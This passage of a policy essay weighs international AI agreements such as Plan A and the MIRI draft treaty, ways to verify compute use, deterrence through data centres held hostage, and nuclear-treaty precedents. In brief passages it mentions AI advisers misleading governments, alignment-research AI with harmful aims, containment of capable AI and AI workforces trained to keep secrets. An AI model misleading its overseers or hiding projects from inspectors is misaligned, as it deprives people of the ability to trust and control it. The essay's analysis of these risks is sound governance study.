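Under the MIRI draft, the joint body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, so China could probably buy better chips than American licences allow now. But the draft's restrictions on research into chip manufacturing would make it harder for China's own chip industry to catch up.

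Plan A would change the balance more. According to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040, the United States would have 35%, China 20% and other countries 45%. The United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China to having less than twice as much. But because total compute would grow about 10,000-fold, the United States would still have more than 4,000 times as much as in 2030.

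Whether an American government would accept this depends on what it wants. Plan A would be much better for a leader that wanted prosperity than for one that wanted supremacy, because returns to wealth diminish faster than returns to military power.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but worries that China would be much better placed to win if the deal broke down and the race resumed. It thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Even so, it judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

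### A long halt or managed progress

The AI Futures Project also sketched an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S according to Timewell, a consultancy. It recommends Plan A instead, and *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to wait too long:

- Agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
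- A secret project with only a few chips could still reach superintelligence eventually.
- Better technology might one day let people train dangerous AI on university equipment, and inspectors could not find every machine of that kind.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent would continue in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project concluded from the first three that governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

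Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to slow the spread of dangerous technology. To deter countries from leaving the treaty, they would require a departing country to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues have less to offer against fading political will. A thirty-year halt starting in 2029 would have to survive seven American presidential elections, while Plan A would face two before 2040. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk of a covert project elsewhere and the risk of leaving the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

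They are more worried about a halt that is too short. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They also doubt that AI can do most of the alignment research, which Plan A requires. AI at the level of the best humans might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable AI would be more dangerous to build. The AI doing the research might also have harmful aims. The AI Futures Project replies that secure data centres could contain AI at the level of the best humans, and that people could get useful work out of it before they fully trusted it.

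So the choice between a long halt and Plan A depends largely on whether people can safely use AI as good as the best human researchers to make stronger AI safe. If they can, a long halt gives up a great deal for a small gain in safety, and may collapse before it achieves anything. If they can't, Plan A leads to the same disaster, though in a more orderly way. Nobody has tried this with AI that capable, so it is hard to justify much confidence either way.

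Governments could start without settling the question, because both proposals involve declaring chips and stopping large training runs. They could use the pause to study alignment and test their inspections, then decide whether to raise the limit. That would keep both options open for a few years if the parties agreed in advance on how to decide. Otherwise, the party that gained most from the pause might refuse to end it.

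### Lives and growth lost to delay

If superhuman AI could cure diseases and make everyone rich, delaying it would mean that some people die whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives on average. On these figures, Plan A would save more lives than it lost, but a thirty-year delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 22.5 points to do the same.

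The calculation leaves out future generations, who could live only if humanity survived. Including them would greatly strengthen the case for delay. Someone who counts only people alive today and thinks the risk is low could reasonably reject a halt of several decades. Scher and colleagues think the risk is high, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since people take strict precautions against much smaller dangers in fields such as nuclear power.

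Under Plan A, most of the benefits of AI would arrive before 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, write that economic growth would roughly double every year despite the slowdown. *Introducing Plan A* imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. It compares this with an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and suggests that people who want rapid growth would get more of it under Plan A than they currently expect. The MIRI draft would provide fewer benefits. It would let existing models and work on specific applications continue, but concedes that the world would give up some useful AI.

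These replies assume that AI is about to become enormously powerful. *Introducing Plan A* admits that it is wrong about everything if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. In that case, Plan A would do less damage than the MIRI limit. AI would never reach Plan A's ceiling, so the ceiling would not slow development, although companies would still lose their secrets and have to accept inspections. The MIRI limit is lower than the computation already used for many models, so it would slow development whether or not superintelligence was close.

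### The need for wise governments

In Plan A, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as its authors expect them to and try to thwart it when that serves their interests. Kevin Frazier of Lawfare, who interviewed Kokotajlo, calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. The authors assume that the government adopts the plan so that they can examine whether it would succeed. They also think China might plausibly agree, because it has similar fears about AI and a tie would suit it when it is losing the race.

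This is a fair way to test a recommendation, but the story depends on more than ten years of good government. One suggestion is that trustworthy AI forecasters could show voters and politicians which policies would work. But AI advisers can also mislead people, as Apex's do in the 80,000 Hours scenario, so a government would first have to choose reliable ones.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and rivalry with China as parts of one problem. He thought that if they became frightened enough to make the deal, they would probably take over the AI companies too. That would undermine the plan's attempt to spread power among many companies.

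Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. They wrote that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. Their stages would be useful even if the two rivals stopped after the second, because both would still have secure lines and advance notice of large training runs. Plan A would be riskier to abandon, because if the two governments gave it up in 2035, both would have far more chips than when they started and a published collection of algorithms that the consortium had judged too dangerous to use.

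## How could each side check that the other complies?

Neither the United States nor China would give up its chance of winning the race in return for a promise alone. Each would want to know that the other's declared data centres followed the rules and that it had no undeclared ones. The second is harder to establish, because a country can let inspectors into its declared data centres but can't show them that no others exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof.

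Inspectors don't have to find every chip, as long as nobody is likely to win the race with the ones they miss. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader that only wanted to avoid catastrophe and defeat would prefer a deal unless its rival had more than about a 41% chance of winning by cheating.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Chips are much easier to track than models or algorithms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, points out that inspectors can measure compute, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Inspectors can already check, or could soon check, facts such as how much compute a company has, where it is and how much of it goes to training.

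Few companies, among them Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and few can make them. The machines that print the most advanced chips all come from one Dutch company. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need huge buildings and as much electricity as a power station produces. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in data centres large enough to declare.

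### From the factory to a declared site

*Introducing Plan A* proposes that the two governments order chip companies to deliver only to licensed customers, and send auditors to the factories to make sure they do. A complete set of records might follow each chip like this:

| Stage | What goes on record | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | The serial number of every finished chip | Whether the factory's output matches its materials and its shipments |
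| Sale | The licensed buyer and the delivery address | Whether the buyer is who it claims to be |
| Arrival | The chip's place in a declared data centre | Whether the chips in the building match the list |
| Use | The work that the owner says the chips are doing | Whether monitoring devices confirm it |
| Disposal | The date and place of destruction | Whether someone really destroyed the chip |

Chips that companies sold before the deal would be harder to find. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how governments trace them in the AI Futures Project's story. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100 equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. (One H100 equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100.) Within a year, the governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute. They still can't trace the chips from about 1%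 of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. Analysts find half of the missing compute in data centres they spot on satellite images, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

Real records have larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and about 3% of the world's. That 3% is three times the share of sales that can't be traced in the story. American sales records wouldn't lead an inspector to these chips, though not all of them would stay missing, since court cases and journalists have already uncovered evidence of nearly 300,000.

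Records can also name the wrong buyer. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. American records also cover less of China's computing power than they used to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speeds. An American inspector would therefore need access to Chinese factories, and would also have to look abroad, because Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries that Epoch's totals for China leave out.

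### Satellites, electricity and visits

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use some of them alone, while others require its rival to admit inspectors or agree on special hardware.

Each side could already use satellites to monitor the other's data centres without needing permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that public lists of data centres vary in accuracy and that satellite images offer an independent check on them. Epoch AI already combines such images with building permits to follow construction in the United States. In a country that published fewer permits, analysts would have to rely more on the images.

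Electricity use is another clue. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 75,000 of them in one place would need about 100 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The same chips would be harder to spot if they were spread across many small sites, but training one model across them would be slower and more difficult.

Inspectors would need permission to visit data centres, but no new technology. They could count the chips, compare serial numbers and look for cables that aren't on the plans. They couldn't tell by looking whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

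### Checking what the chips are doing

Each side could check the other's compliance by monitoring its chips. Several recent designs put the monitors outside the chip. Monitors built into the chips would require each side to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with, and they would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps, devices that copy the signals in a cable, on every cable that carries information between a group of chips and the outside world. Together with two closely related designs, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, their proposal would work roughly like this:

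1. The tap calculates a hash of the data, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.
2. The inspector receives the hashes, while the owner of the data centre keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner puts that data into a group of computers with no outside connection. They check it against the hashes and repeat the calculations, to see whether the declared model really gives the recorded answers.
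5. The inspector learns only the result, in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Random selection reduces the number of records an inspector has to check. If a company has falsified 1% of its records, an inspector who checks 500 at random has a 99.3% chance of picking at least one false record, whether the company has a million records or a billion. If the company has falsified only 0.1%, the chance falls to 39%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 records to raise it to 95%.

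The same records could show that a site only runs existing models. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the time that the chips were busy, little time is left for secret training. Because AI can now help with AI research, a treaty would also have to check what people use the models for, which is harder. Software on the isolated computers would have to read the requests, which is far more intrusive than confirming that an approved model answered them.

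None of this technology is ready for a treaty. *Introducing Plan A* says that it would take one or two years to prepare, but its author may be too hopeful, having recommended grants to groups that are building it. The engineering firm Amodo is making a pilot system for a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design.

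Some basic engineering problems remain unsolved. Chips inside a data centre exchange data as light through optical fibres, and a tap has to divert some of that light. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says it isn't clear whether the remaining signal would need amplifying, or whether factories could make enough taps in time. He suggests first demonstrating a system for sites that only run existing models. No government has yet tried to defeat any of these systems, so their security against a determined state is unproven.

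Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to verification. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

*Introducing Plan A* credits the AI Futures Project with the estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto notes a different figure in the story, where each side is confident after the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. The number of hidden chips implied by either figure depends on which total the percentage refers to.

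| Total | Hidden if inspectors miss 1.5% |
|---|---|
| A country with 5 million chips | 75,000 |
| China at the end of 2025, about 2 million H100 equivalents | 30,000 |
| The world in early 2026, about 20 million H100 equivalents | 300,000 |

*Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5% figure both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's chips and all of them were in China, China would be hiding about 15% of its compute rather than 1.5%.

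Public counts are also too rough to support such a precise estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group corrected an error that had added about a million H100 equivalents, or about 5%, to its world total, the best-known public count. That error was more than three times as large as the share that inspectors are supposed to miss, though governments with access to company accounts should do better.

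Even 75,000 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. A group of 16, the largest that the draft leaves unregistered, would need about five years. These figures assume that each chip runs at a typical 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

### Why a secret project might need more than a decade

A training run above the treaty's limit is still a long way from an intelligence explosion, because researchers have to try a huge number of ideas and test the best ones at large scale. In the AI Futures Project's story, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth as much research compute as everyone else combined. That is the main reason the forecasters think it would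 need more than a decade. They give such a project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The 500,000 is only 0.25% of the 200 million. If inspectors missed 1.5% and a single project held everything they missed, that project would have 3 million, six times as many.

Better algorithms matter even more. After four years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, 75,000 hidden chips could do as much as 6 million could at the start, more than the whole country had. The forecast of more than a decade would be wrong if algorithms kept improving at that rate for ten years and the secret project got every improvement. This is why Plan A relies on more compute rather than better algorithms, but nobody knows whether governments could hold back algorithms for that long.

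A secret project would also have much less left to discover if the deal began after AI had learned to do most AI research, because it could start with a copy of that AI. New hardware could undermine the estimate too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects unconventional computers to be at least a million times more efficient and to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. That is a bold forecast, but if it came true, inspectors who counted only conventional computers would miss the far more efficient ones.

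Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits, but only for a while. After three years of algorithmic progress at the same rate, the 16 unregistered chips would need about two months, rather than five years, to train a model as capable as one at today's limit. To restore the five years, governments would have to register every H100. Eventually they would have to watch ordinary computers, and there are far too many of those to inspect.

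Each side might keep a small secret project in case the other has one, and both could end up with secret projects that neither much wanted. This is a stronger reason to cheat than the one another reader gave, which was that China could gain from a secret project that never won, because the deal would slow America down in the meantime. China would get that benefit from the deal without cheating.

### What inspection could expose

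A company's data centre holds its trained models, its algorithms and its customers' private conversations. A rival's inspectors could learn much of this, so more thorough checking can weaken security. The designs with hashes address this risk by leaving the data with its owner and letting only the agreed result out of the isolated computers. Those computers are the weak point, because they would hold one company's secrets beside equipment that a rival government has to trust. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that each side repeat and cross-check the other's calculations. It would eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but these are still far too slow for large AI models.

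Under Plan A, only customers' use of AI would stay private, so companies would have fewer secrets for an inspector to steal. But an army would still not want a rival to know which AI it uses or what it asks. Governments might exempt military sites, but the exemption could easily cover more chips than the inspectors missed elsewhere. If a country with 5 million chips exempted 5% of them, inspectors couldn't check 250,000 chips.

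One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the monitoring itself, finding real-time monitoring of all compute by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence. The plan answers much of this objection at first, because it starts with large data centres and leaves personal computers alone. That answer gets weaker each time better algorithms force the governments to lower the threshold for monitoring.

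### People who know about cheating

Chip counts and network taps can't detect a new idea, and the first sign of it might be a model that was already dangerous. Inspectors would have to rely on people to discover research on new ideas earlier. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists staff interviews and controls on personnel among its methods, and Amodo wants technical checks used alongside intelligence agencies, audits and whistle-blowers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also expect reliable lie detectors by 2040, but nobody has yet shown that such a device works.

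Governments could protect whistle-blowers now, with rewards, a safe place to live abroad and laws against retaliation. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is then 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 20 do. The 1% is invented, and the chance would be much lower in a country that imprisons people for revealing state secrets.

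AI could reduce these chances further, because a secret project that needs hundreds of engineers today might later need only a few managers and an AI workforce trained to keep the secret.

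## What would stop a party from breaking the agreement?

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to act on the report. No court or police force can make the United States or China comply, so each would keep an agreement on AI only while that seemed better than breaking it. A deal that suits both sides when they sign it may later stop suiting one of them. If the other side expects this, it may refuse to sign or attack first.

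### Why a promise might not hold

This is the commitment problem, which Fearon described in 1995 in the same article as his $100 example. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it underlies several different causes of war.

Suppose a state has 40% of the power that it and its rival hold between them. The rival is growing faster, so the state expects its share to fall to 10%. A strike now would destroy 15% of the two sides' combined power, leaving the state with 25% of the original total and the rival with 60%.

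The state and its rival would both do better under a peaceful deal that permanently gave the state 30% and the rival 70%. The rival might offer this sincerely. But once the state can defend only 10%, the rival can take the other 20% with little fighting, and nobody can make it honor the deal. The state would therefore end up with 25% if it strikes and 10% if it waits, so it strikes, even though both sides know all the numbers and would have preferred the deal.

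Powell showed that the speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the state were losing one point a year, it would lose 15 points now by striking to avoid a small loss that the rival could offset with a concession each year. If 30 points shift at once, the rival may be unable to concede enough beforehand to make waiting worthwhile. AI that doubled its owner's strength every few weeks would be an extreme case of rapid change.

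Limits on AI prevent the shift in power only while both sides observe them. The weaker side also needs leverage that will still work against the stronger side after power has shifted.

How strong that hold must be depends on what a party could gain by cheating. Suppose that keeping the agreement gives a party half of everything, cheating unpunished gives it everything, and cheating and being punished leaves it with a tenth. On average, the party then does better by cheating unless the chance of punishment is above about 56%. If inspectors detect 90% of cheating but the rival has only a 60% chance of acting on what they find, the chance of punishment is 54%, so cheating is still slightly better. Even perfect inspectors would raise that chance only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the will to punish cheating can matter as much as the ability to detect it.

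### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, described a deterrent that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. If one state tried to win sole control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking a training run or, in the last resort, by bombing a data centre, and a state that expected this would not try. Katzke and Futerman saw such attacks as a danger of the race, but under MAIM the fear of them would prevent the race.

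The threat works only under three conditions:

- the rivals can see the project in time
- they have an attack that would set it back far enough
- they can carry out the attack without starting a larger war

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who doubt that these conditions hold. They worry that a project might be hard to observe, that nobody has drawn clear red lines, and that sabotage could escalate. They also think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison with MAD to work.

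Satellite images can't show whether the AI in a data centre is a better office assistant or the start of an intelligence explosion. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. During that period, a state might attack a harmless project or leave a decisive one alone.

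An attack might also achieve too little. If sabotage delays the leader by three months and the attacker is four months behind, the attacker is still a month behind. It then has to repeat the attack against people who know how it got in last time. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller want for the American AI industry would make a successful attack harder still, which would protect the United States but also weaken the threat that is supposed to restrain it.

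To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures are sensible but require a good deal of cooperation, and rivals that adopted all of them would already have part of a treaty.

Supporters reply that MAIM describes the situation states are already in, and that inspections and cooperation can be built on it. No state needs permission to sabotage another, but the ability to attack deters a rival only if the rival knows what would provoke an attack and believes it would come. A treaty would help with the first condition, because a limit on computation would make it much clearer to both sides what would provoke an attack.

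*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a later clarification of the proposal, accepts that a monopoly on power would probably require undermining nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar", but argues that there are several ways to do it. A government that trusted its submarines to survive might not risk a war to stop a foreign training run, especially an early one, when sabotage would be easiest. The paper also accepts that states can't reliably deter terrorists, so governments would still have to keep large numbers of chips away from them.

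### Data centres as hostages

Plan A builds a threat of this kind, called mutually assured compute destruction, into the agreement itself. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of MAIM. Kokotajlo explained it in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began, in either of two ways:

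- **Codes:** American chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States.
- **Location:** The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where Chinese troops could reach them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada.

Kokotajlo recommends using both, because politicians may distrust a technical switch that somebody could hack. If troops arrived, he expects the staff would destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. This would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

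According to Forethought, each country would also keep in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, about as much compute as it had before the deal. Destroying the rest would return both sides to roughly the hardware they started with, though they would keep whatever they had learned about algorithms and chip design.

Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to be very expensive for the side that orders it, so that nobody does it over a dispute about tariffs. In one of his examples, a Chinese company begins work on AI that keeps learning while people use it, which could break existing safety methods. The United States objects, but the Chinese regulator thinks the work is safe. If the Americans were only moderately worried, they would use trade restrictions and other ordinary pressure. They would destroy the data centres only if they feared the new AI more than wrecking their own economy.

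Host countries might refuse to take the data centres. Zvi quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the world had chosen Canada as a soft target. Zvi doesn't think this is one of the harder problems if the economics work. Kokotajlo would choose other countries, and he thinks several would want the income and influence. But a host could seize or destroy the data centres, so the two rivals would have to trust it too.

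### Seizure and false alarms

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately exposed data centres could invite seizure, sabotage or a pre-emptive strike, or might be destroyed by one side in a false alarm. A country's nuclear submarines can survive a surprise attack, so its leaders can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Data centres designed to be easy targets would not survive one, so Friedman thinks governments would be under pressure to act before losing them.

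That pressure would be weaker if each side could still retaliate after losing its own data centres. Chinese troops near Mongolia could destroy the American chips there even after China lost its own in Canada, so striking first would not protect the United States. But by the 2030s those troops might depend on AI that ran in the Canadian data centres. Whoever struck first might then escape retaliation, and Friedman's objection would apply in full. Armies could avoid this by running their AI on hardware outside the rival's reach.

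Seizure is harder to rule out. China would control the codes for the American chips in Mongolia, so if it captured the chips intact, it could keep them running. Preventing that would depend on the staff destroying the chips in time. Requiring codes from both governments seems an obvious improvement, because neither could then run the chips alone.

False alarms are the most serious of these dangers. A critic of the AI Futures Project pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each nuclear power knows the others can detect one. No instrument can detect an intelligence explosion so clearly. He compared detecting one to learning of a nuclear launch from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. Plan A would publish live records of what research data centres were doing, so governments would at least argue from the same evidence. But Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that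 regulators will look at such evidence and approve something dangerous. They could also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm over something safe.

The codes could limit the damage from a false alarm. If designers made the chips stop without destroying themselves, a frightened government could withhold its code for a week while experts investigated. The pause would be disruptive, but both sides could recover. Physical destruction would make more sense as a second step.

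One side might also start the destruction because it expected to gain. The same critic imagined that China might rely less on AI chips than the United States and come out ahead if both lost them. In Forethought's figures for 2040, the United States would increase its lead in compute, from less than twice China's to ten times as much. Whether either country gained overall would depend on how much of its economy it lost. The critic expects both governments to foresee this and hesitate to sign, because they would be accepting a definite danger from their greatest rival while the danger from AI still seems vague. The AI Futures Project's team replied that even a loose arrangement with transparency and the threat of destruction would be much better than neither.

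### Would a rival carry out the threat?

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that the data centres would be destroyed quickly enough, or at all. He worries that a violator might finish an intelligence explosion within days, or copy its new models and algorithms out of the data centres just before they were destroyed. It might also have secretly disabled the codes and prepared troops to defend the buildings. He suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. He also wants AI everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

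On speed, Kokotajlo answers that live public records would expose a violation much faster than monthly visits, which would leave a company a month between visits to do as it liked. This is a good answer if the violator leaves the monitors alone, but Davidson is worried about a state that has already tampered with them.

His greater worry is that the victim would choose not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. Here, the victim would hold back from destroying the violator's data centres because it would then lose its own, and this would let the violator win. If the United States broke the deal and China found out, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own as well and return to its old disadvantage in compute. The United States may also have already saved its new models elsewhere.

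Being able to destroy the data centres would not be enough, either, because a violator could soon replace the chips if it kept its chip factories, and rebuild the factories if it kept its robots. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots within the rival's reach too. Davidson points out that by then they might make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to loosen limits on its exports, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

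Kokotajlo concedes that governments might not stop a country that breaks the agreement. He imagines a new American president who strongly favours AI, and companies that claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine, so they let the Americans go ahead. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have gained several years to study the problem, and because frightened countries would have acted.

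The last part of his answer doesn't resolve Davidson's objection. China might be very frightened and still not carry out its threat to destroy the data centres, because doing so would hurt its chances of winning the race that followed. It would do so only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than losing.

Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, much as the American Baruch Plan of 1946 was meant to make punishment for secret atomic work certain by removing the veto. But it would also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm. The AI would need to be trustworthy enough to make a decision that could ruin two economies, and Plan A doesn't forecast AI that trustworthy until about 2040.

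### The dry tinder objection

If nobody destroyed the new data centres, a failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than no agreement. In July 2026 Davidson compared Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry wood to help study the fire. The wood represents the compute that accumulates during the slowdown.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After Plan A's first hundredfold increase, in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and after the second, in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also use all the published algorithms that the joint consortium had banned. Because the plan spreads AI widely,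 many more companies and countries could do this, so each would have more reason to fear that another was about to.

A reader of Forethought's post replied that extra compute can't speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, a researcher with a thousand times as many chips still has to wait a week. If a tenth of the original year were this kind of waiting, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. This would still be frightening, but governments could do a lot more in five weeks than in a day. Nobody knows how much unavoidable waiting there would be.

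Whether the danger from building up chips outweighs the benefit of delay depends mainly on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson gives two extreme cases. In one, an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, so a faster one can hardly make things worse. In the other, a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction is only 10%, so building up chips could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

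The table covers the cases in between. It assumes that a lasting deal carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier bargaining example, and shows how likely the deal can be to collapse with the chips intact before it does more harm than good. The figures in the middle column are guesses.

| Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal collapses and the chips remain | The deal is worthwhile if the chance of such a collapse is below |
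|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 60% | 80% | 73% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% |

Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gave the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If every such failure left the chips intact, the overall risk in the second row would be slightly higher with the deal (about 31%) than without it (30%). If the rivals destroyed the chips in half of these cases and the risk then returned to its original level, the overall risk with the deal would fall to about 24%, making the deal worthwhile. In the first row, the deal would still raise the risk from 10% to 17%.

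Kokotajlo thinks that in the present race, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. On his view, the third row is closest to the truth, and even an unreliable deal is worth having. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is about 10% should worry much more about the tinder.

Davidson prefers a hardware freeze, under which a country that broke the deal would first have to spend time building data centres. Kokotajlo called the freeze "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, his team also counted Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones.

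He still prefers more chips, for several reasons. One is that governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of the current kind. Extra compute could also make safer designs practical. If a safe design needed ten times as much computation as an unsafe one, a world that kept adding chips could make up the difference after a year or two of growth, whereas a world with a fixed number would get only a tenth as much useful work. And new data centres would produce most of the economic growth that is supposed to keep people in favour of the deal.

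The safety argument is strong, but the argument from reversibility depends on governments destroying the chips, and nobody has shown that they could do this quickly or would choose to.

### How New START and the Iran deal ended

*Introducing Plan A* uses two nuclear agreements as precedents for how long a deal might last. The first START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear forces from 1994 to 2009. New START followed about 14 months later, in 2011, and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Together, the two treaties lasted about thirty years.

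The inspections ended nearly six years before the limits did. Both countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limit on warheads. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so it expired in February 2026. That September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons.

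The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. In return, other countries lifted sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, fairly close to the level used in weapons.

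A war over something else undermined one agreement, and an election ended American participation in the other. Neither ended because inspectors caught a secret weapons programme. Better monitoring of chips would not protect an AI deal from a war or an election. Two cases can't establish how long such a deal would last, but they suggest that anyone whose plan needs ten years of uninterrupted cooperation should expect at least one serious crisis.

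The legal form may have made some difference. The Senate approved New START, and the treaty survived Trump's first term, though the two countries extended it only two days before it would have expired. The Senate never approved the Iran deal as a treaty, so a new president could leave it on his own authority. Friedman recommends domestic laws that can survive a change of leader, along with narrow obligations at first, concessions that each side can reverse, and withdrawal periods. Such laws might restrain an American president, but Russia suspended New START even though it had also ratified the treaty.

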